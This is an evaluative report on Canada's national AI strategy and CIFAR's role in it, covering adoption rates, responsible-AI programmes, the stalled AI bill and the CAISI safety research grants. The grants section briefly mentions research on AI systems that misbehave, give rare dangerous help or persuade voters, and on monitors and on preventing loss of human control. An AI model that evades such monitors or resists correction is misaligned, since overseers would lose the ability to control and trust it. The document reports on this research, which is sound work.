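ISED reports that only 4.7 per cent of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2024, which put Canada 28th in the OECD. The C.D. Howe Institute ranks it 20th for 2023. The two rankings may rest on different data, so they do not reliably show that Canada fell eight places in one year. The government's "AI for All" strategy of June 2026 uses a starting figure of 12 per cent. Adoption has probably grown since 2024, although the government may have measured it differently.

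Outside critics accept that Canada is strong in research but argue that the economy has gained too little from it. The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, wrote in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy* that eight years after the first strategy, research leadership had not produced broad gains in innovation or productivity, and that few companies other than large ones were using AI.

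This is mainly a criticism of the government's priorities, since bodies other than CIFAR are responsible for most of the strategy's work on adoption. Research Chairs can also do little about the obstacles that ISED describes. In a 2021 Statistics Canada survey, 69 per cent of businesses had trouble identifying a business case for AI, and 28 per cent of those not using it did not know what tools were available. Canadian AI companies also have trouble raising money.

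But CIFAR cannot dismiss the criticism entirely, because its reports cite national economic figures as evidence of the strategy's success. If CIFAR counts a rise in foreign technology investment in the strategy's favour, it should also count low adoption against the strategy. It would be more consistent to judge CIFAR's part of the strategy on research and training alone.

CIFAR answered in 2023 that it and the institutes were already closing the gap. The institutes had nearly 300 industry partners and ran programmes for small and medium-sized companies. ISED's later evidence suggests that these programmes help the companies that take part. Seventy-nine per cent of the partners who answered its surveys reported a significant improvement in their AI capabilities, and 53 per cent had developed at least one new AI product or tool. However, only 20 to 30 per cent of each institute's partners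 replied, and satisfied companies may have been more willing to do so.

The larger problem is that the institutes have too few partners to change the national adoption rate much, even if every partnership succeeded. They had 713 in 2024–25, in a country with more than a million employers. ISED also found that small and medium-sized companies wanted more help than the institutes could provide.

The federal government has since put much more money into adoption. Its "AI for All" strategy includes more than C$2 billion for programmes to expand AI use and teach people about AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026), although some of those measures were not new. Universities have welcomed the strategy's support for research and talent. In University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research,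 training and commercialization*, Robert Asselin, who heads an association of 15 research universities, said the strategy "doubles down" on both and credited them for Canada's leadership in AI.

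## What the reports and the team said about responsible AI

CIFAR has also credited the strategy with promoting "responsible AI", but the meaning of the phrase has changed. Around 2020 CIFAR mostly meant discussion of AI's effects on society. In 2023 the figures it reported covered women in the AI workforce, diversity training and events. Since late 2024 it has also funded research on making AI systems safe.

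### The AI and Society programme

The AI and Society programme was part of the strategy's original design. It brought together researchers, officials and others to discuss AI's economic, ethical, legal and policy effects. In AICan 2020, CIFAR counted 10 events and workshops, 354 participants, 20 countries and seven publications.

All seven publications seem to have come out of workshops. Two dealt with military AI, two with children, and the others with democracy, sustainability, and the effect of recommendation systems on culture. CIFAR took up these subjects more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. But the counts measure only how much discussion CIFAR organised, and the report includes little about what anyone did differently as a result.

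The programme produced "Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence", a position paper that followed 20 months of discussions among Indigenous people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. Jason Edward Lewis, a Concordia University professor who co-led the work, argued that most AI guidelines, unlike most Indigenous ways of thinking, put humans at the centre. Many Indigenous cultures have protocols for dealing respectfully with non-humans. Lewis thought these could help people work out what they are building AI for and what relationship they want with it.

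Caroline Running Wolf, another contributor, was concerned about data, which she said can include Indigenous communities' sacred stories and the voices of their ancestors. The paper combines design guidelines with essays, artwork, poetry and descriptions of prototypes. It gives designers a starting point but can't serve as a checklist for certifying a product.

CIFAR's pandemic work was more directly connected to government. Canada's Chief Science Advisor asked CIFAR to consider new technologies for responding to COVID-19, especially contact-tracing apps, which warn people who may have been near someone infected. CIFAR set up an expert group to examine the technical, social, legal and ethical questions, and published the group's principles and recommendations on 30 April 2020 as *Society, Technology and Ethics in a Pandemic*. AICan 2020 mentions the recommendations but doesn't list them or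 explain what the government did with them.

The assessment that CIFAR produced with Accenture that year also has a section on responsible AI, mostly about other organisations' work. Chowdhury and colleagues described the Montréal Declaration, ten ethical principles developed under the leadership of the Université de Montréal. They also listed a UNESCO consultation on AI ethics, the federal government's Digital Charter, and the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France founded.

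CIFAR led none of these. The strategy has some connection to the UNESCO consultation because it funds Mila, which helped run the consultation. The others are evidence that Canada was active in AI ethics, but weak evidence of what the strategy achieved.

### What CIFAR counted in 2023

AICan 2023 included a page of statistics on responsible AI. Canada ranked first in the world for growth since 2019 in the number of women working in AI, which rose by 67 per cent in 2022–23 alone. CIFAR and the institutes had 30 training programmes on equity, diversity and inclusion, and CIFAR had held 33 events and activities to advance responsible AI since 2017.

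These figures measure activity and who works in AI. All three could double without anyone testing whether an AI system was safe, although a more diverse team may notice problems that others would miss, and training may teach people to look for them. The growth rate is also an incomplete measure of diversity, because women's share of the workforce can stay low while their number rises quickly.

ISED found that the institutes ran between 14 and 25 projects a year on AI's effects on society, against a target of two. In its survey of the institutes' business partners, 22 per cent of respondents reported better AI ethics and governance after working with an institute, the lowest figure for any of the five capabilities covered. For developing AI models, 64 per cent reported improvement. The low figure for ethics and governance suggests that responsible AI was a small part of what most partners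 gained. It does not mean that the institutes taught ethics badly, since many partners probably came for technical help.

AICan 2023 is more specific about responsible AI in its researcher profiles than in its statistics. Foutse Khomh, a Chair at Mila, had studied the gaps between principles and practice in AI policies around the world. Khomh also helped launch Confiance IA, a Quebec initiative in which companies and public bodies develop methods for building trustworthy AI. Sheila McIlraith, a Chair at the Vector Institute, worked on a University of Toronto programme that teaches undergraduates to consider ethics when they study and design technology.

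CIFAR applied the label "responsible AI" loosely. It also included Alona Fyshe's research, although she uses scans of infants' brains to study how language develops and how to improve AI language models. Her public talks about AI fit the label better.

The report discusses generative AI only in general terms. CIFAR wrote that wide use of the technology made responsible development more important, and that countries needed a shared understanding of how to manage the risks through regulation, but it did not propose any rules. It also wrote that Canada "continues to lead" in this area, which was hard to justify when Canada had not passed an AI law.

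### Strome's testimony on the AI bill

Strome was more critical when she spoke in about 2024 to a parliamentary committee studying the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a federal bill to regulate AI, particularly in "high-impact" uses. In her opening statement, she said that the strategy had built a deep pool of talent but that Canada "has not kept up in our regulatory approaches and infrastructure".

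She asked the committee to prioritise speed, flexibility and investment. In her view, Canada should regulate quickly and coordinate its rules with those of its partners, which would help innovation by giving companies more stability and making it easier for them to sell their products abroad. The rules would also have to adapt to unexpected uses of AI, and she wanted the government to involve the public in developing and refining them.

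Strome said the government needed to invest in hiring people who understood the technology, as the United States and Britain were doing. She also asked for money and computing power for Canadian companies and public institutions. That request was more about competitiveness than enforcing the law.

She clearly argued for regulation in her statement but left the hardest choices open. She welcomed amendments that defined high-impact systems, but she did not discuss whether the definition was right or suggest what penalties companies should face. Speed and flexibility can also conflict. Parliament can pass a broad law quickly and leave the details for later, but then it must approve the law without knowing how strict it will be.

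The bill was still stalled in committee in November 2024, according to BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*. It later "died on the order paper", meaning the parliamentary session ended before it became law (Manjengwa, 2026, *Six key takeaways from Canada’s AI strategy*). For the 2026 strategy, ISED's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls for modern privacy and online safety laws. These could deal with some of the harms AI causes, but they would not necessarily cover every high-impact use.

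### The safety institute and CIFAR's research programme

While the bill was stalled, the government launched CAISI, its AI safety institute, in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR received C$27 million for a research programme, apparently out of that sum. CAISI's job is to assess AI risks, test AI systems and give guidance on matters such as privacy and detecting AI-generated content. This work does not replace the law that Strome wanted.

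CAISI has two streams of research. Through CIFAR, it funds projects that researchers propose. The government directs the second stream with the National Research Council. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* reported that the second stream had 13 projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection.

CIFAR appointed two of its Chairs to direct its programme. Nicolas Papernot of the Vector Institute studies privacy and security in machine learning, including how to remove specific data from a trained AI system. Catherine Régis of Mila is a law professor who works on human rights, health care and global AI governance. Brooks (2024) explained in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* that they chair a council that sets priorities and decides which projects to fund. The council includes representatives of the three institutes, whose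 own researchers receive many of the grants. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it is a reason for outside reviews of the results.

By the end of March 2026 CIFAR had announced 24 projects.

| Announced | Projects | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten Catalyst grants, mostly for technical research | C$100,000 each for one year |
| November 2025 | Two Solution Networks, on fake evidence in courts and on AI's bias against dialects | C$700,000 each |
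| February 2026 | Four projects in the Alignment Project, an international effort led by the UK AI Security Institute | C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year |
| March 2026 | Eight Catalyst projects in the social sciences and humanities | More than C$1 million in total |

In the first 16 months after the launch, these awards came to a little over C$4 million, about 15 per cent of CIFAR's C$27 million. At that pace, CIFAR would spend less than two-thirds of the money in five years, though a slow start is understandable because the council did not begin meeting until January 2025.

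Recipients of the first grants included several researchers whom CIFAR had already presented as leaders in responsible AI. According to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), Khomh and two colleagues would develop safety tests for AI in robots, software coding and self-driving cars. McIlraith would turn written guidance, such as a training manual, into formal rules for AI agents. Yoshua Bengio would try to uncover the hidden reasons behind an AI system's decisions, aiming to build a monitor for AI agents.

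The programme's scope has since widened. In February 2025, its directors said it would focus at first on current and emerging risks, not on the possibility that highly intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). By January 2026, its aims included preventing the loss of human control over AI systems, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026).

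The Alignment Project grants followed a month later. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. One of the four projects in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) concerns failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous help once in ten million conversations, a test of ten thousand will almost certainly miss it. Bei Jiang of Amii plans to estimate how often such failures occur, using statistical methods designed for rare events. Linglong Kong, also of Amii, will study whether further training can reliably correct an AI system that has begun to misbehave, or whether developers need stronger safeguards.

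The eight projects in the March round return to some of the AI and Society programme's concerns. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes one in which researchers and Indigenous partners will design and test a community-led system for governing AI. In another, researchers will survey voters several times to find out whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot make people easier to persuade. Unlike a count of workshops, these projects could produce evidence of how AI affects people.

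Strome told BetaKit that CAISI's research would help governments decide how to use and regulate AI, and would lay a foundation for Canadian businesses to adopt it. She also thought that Canada's concentration of researchers gave the country a chance to have "an outsized impact" on AI safety internationally. It is too early to judge most of this, because the grant announcements describe plans. Her hope for regulation also depends on Parliament passing a law that the research could help enforce.

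### Is the money enough?

The 2026 strategy includes an extra C$50 million for CAISI's work on emerging risks, technical research and transparent evaluations of AI models, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*.

Manjengwa, who leads AI education at Mila, considers this far too little. She pointed out that it is roughly 2 per cent of a package worth more than C$2.3 billion, and that Britain launched its own institute with £100 million (about C$170 million). She mainly argues that companies have good reasons to pay for computing and startups, but safety is a public good that only the government may be willing to fund.

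The argument about public goods is persuasive, but the British comparison makes Canada look worse than it should. The C$50 million is an expansion that brings CAISI's total commitments to about C$100 million, and Britain has a much larger population. However, the British figure covers only the launch.

Ottawa also supports safety work outside CAISI. In September 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026) reported a federal investment of C$150 million in LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is building a new kind of AI model. That is more than five times CIFAR's C$27 million. The government is evidently willing to spend more on safety, but much of the new money is not going to CIFAR.

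ISED's evaluators heard that discussion of responsible AI had become much more international during the strategy's second phase, and that the government had not fully anticipated or funded CIFAR's part in it, so CIFAR and other participating institutions were "cross-subsidizing" the work from their own budgets. The evaluators recommended that ISED explore ways to give CIFAR specific support for international partnerships in areas such as responsible AI.

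This finding rests on interviews, including some with CIFAR staff, who stood to benefit from more funding. ISED gave no figure for the subsidy. The Alignment Project grants show that some international safety research now has federal money through CAISI, but they do not cover all of CIFAR's work with other countries.

### Leading or catching up

The best argument that Canada led is that it had invested in the right people early. All ten safety grants in June 2025 went to projects with at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair. People ISED interviewed said the terms of the Chairs' funding had let them move quickly into new subjects such as AI safety. A country without such a group would have had to recruit one first. CIFAR had also been bringing lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists together for years before most governments worried about chatbots.

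The argument that Canada lagged is mainly about timing. CIFAR's dedicated safety programme came two years after ChatGPT, whose abilities Strome said had surprised many governments and technologists. When Manjengwa wrote in June 2026, Canada still had no general AI law, although the European Union's AI Act was already in force. She called Canada "late to the party" and suggested that it adapt the European rules instead of starting from scratch.

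Both arguments are sound, because one is about researchers and the other is about testing and law. CIFAR is not to blame for the bill's failure, and Strome had urged Parliament to act. But CIFAR chose what to count in 2023, when Chairs such as Khomh were already working on safer AI. It could have reported which AI systems its researchers had tested, what faults they found and whether anyone fixed them.
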